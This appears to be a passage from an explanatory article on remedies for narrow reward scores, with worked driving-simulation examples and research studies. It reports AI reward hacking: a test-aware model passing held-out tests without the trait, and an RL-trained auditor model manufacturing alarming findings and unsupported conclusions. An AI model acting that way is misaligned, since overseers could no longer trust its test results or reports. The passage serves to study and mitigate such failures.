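In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems in language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents optimised several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised and in longer simulated conversations. This shows that optimising a set of scores can bring real improvement when people already understand the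 problem and can measure it. The study is weaker evidence about problems that no benchmark covers.

A held-out outcome loses its value if developers use it too often. If an engineer compares 100 equally good policies on a noisy held-out test and keeps the best, the winner will appear, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. AIDE² faced this problem because it used the private grade to choose among 100 agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested selected agents on four more benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, so the improvement was not just luck.

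Reward-seeking is a more serious problem for this remedy. A model that identifies a held-out test and predicts what it rewards can pass without having the trait. Keeping the data private does not prevent this if the test's purpose is obvious.

### More outcomes in the score

The most direct remedy for a narrow score is to add what it omits. In the care example, suppose the engineer adds harm to cyclists to the score with a weight of w:

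score = −[10/(1 + x) + w × 10/(1 + y)]

| Weight on harm to cyclists | Care the driver chooses for cyclists (y) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10.08 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.33 |

The added term's weight doesn't have to be exact. A quarter of the correct weight is enough to remove almost all of the avoidable harm, though a weight of 0.01 achieves very little. An engineer with limited time may therefore achieve more by finding a missing outcome than by fine-tuning the weights of those already in the score.

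However, the engineer has to know what the score is missing. If a third kind of harm followed the same formula and the score left it out, the driver would still give it no care. Total harm would be 13.33, compared with 6.92 if the driver divided the care equally among all three.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding the planted behaviour. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

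The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one separately, and they used models with nothing to find for half of the training. These harmless models let the reward account for false alarms, which the earlier rewards had neglected. The trained auditor scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms, and its audits were slightly better than a much larger model's. Rosu and Wang found that the harmless models were necessary to keep false alarms low, while the comparisons made the reward harder to hack.

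The main drawback of adding reward terms is the labour involved. Cornelisse and colleagues report that Gigaflow's driving policy needed nine individually tuned terms, and they consider such tuning brittle. Each new term also needs its own measurement, which the agent may learn to game.

### Staying close to human behaviour

A designer can also limit how far the policy departs from human behaviour. Human drivers leave room for cyclists whether or not anyone counts close passes, so a policy that stays close to how they drive preserves some of what the score omits, without the designer having to list it in advance.

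Suppose the typical human driver splits care evenly, and the engineer adds a penalty of 0.1 × (x − 5)² for departing from that split. A driver who minimises counted harm plus the penalty stops at about x = 6, with a total harm of 3.43 instead of 10.91.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested this idea on simulated cars in 2026. They first used behaviour cloning to train an "anchor" policy on a small amount of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. During self-play, the policy also paid a penalty for differing from the anchor:

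penalty = λ × Σ p(a) × log[p(a)/π(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a, π(a) is the new policy's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the anchor brakes 80% of the time in some situation. The sum is zero if the new policy does the same and 0.83 if it brakes only 20% of the time. Training averages the sum over the situations the new policy encounters, including ones that no human driver in the data faced.

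The researchers then placed each policy in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users replayed recorded human movements.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

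Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the cars also left the road more than twice as often, so their overall success rate hardly changed. An engineer who looked only at that rate would conclude the data had made no difference.

The remaining collisions were also less serious. About 50 at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph without human data, compared with about one when human data was used. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level. In videos, the anchored cars kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions, although the reward did not include any of these behaviours.

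Imitation alone did much worse with so little data. A policy trained only to imitate 30 minutes of human driving had at-fault collisions in 12.5% of scenes, compared with 1.6% for one trained on 52 days. Self-play apparently taught the cars to avoid collisions, while the human data guided them towards solutions that work when people are around.

Anchored cars were slower, with episodes averaging 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 without the anchor. Some of this is an improvement, because the unanchored cars drove much faster than people do. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies still had at-fault collision rates between 2.1% and 2.8%. All the tests took place in simulation, and the replayed road users could not react to the car.

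The remedy also relies on people behaving well. If human drivers regularly pass cyclists too closely, the anchor will pull the policy towards doing the same. Cornelisse and colleagues used only data from the car that made each recording, because that data is typically the best in the scene. An engineer with more varied recordings could build the anchor from drivers with high Exchange Values, but nobody has tested this combination.

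### Preparing for the worst plausible aim

Penalties for departing from a reference policy require the designer to decide how strong the penalty should be. Liu and colleagues derive its strength from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They imagine an adversary who can choose any true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and they train the policy to do as well as possible against the worst choice. This means maximising the guaranteed improvement:

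r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The policy gains by improving the proxy, but it pays for doing so through unusual behaviour.

In one of the five test environments, the proxy rewards the average speed of traffic, while the true reward depends on commuting time. A car could raise the average speed by blocking others from joining a motorway, which would lengthen their commutes. Another simulates the response to a pandemic, and its proxy ignores political consequences.

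Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also penalises departures from a reference policy. The new method had better worst-case results and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison favours it somewhat, because it is trained for that measure. In a fairer test, they sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy, in the traffic and pandemic environments. The new method's rewards were higher on average and varied less, which is good evidence that it protects against more than the worst case.

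The designer doesn't know the correlation, since measuring it would require the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose. The penalty relative to the proxy is more than six times as strong at 0.3 as at 0.9. If the assumed correlation is too low, the policy will be overcautious and gain little from training. The guarantee is lost if it is too high.

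Liu and colleagues also developed a version for designers who know which outcomes matter but not how to weight them. It shows which weights would make the policy look worst, which can help them find flaws in the score. But it performed worse when evaluated with outcomes that were missing during training. The general version, which doesn't assume a list of outcomes, was barely affected, so it is the better choice for a designer who is unsure whether the list is complete.

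Both versions need an accurate estimate of how far the policy has departed from the reference. A neural network makes this estimate by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Training the network more thoroughly made policies less likely to enter situations that the reference policy never visited, but took more computation. In the pandemic environment and a glucose-monitoring simulation, the network flagged no such situations for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events, which would be a serious weakness in driving, where crashes are rare.
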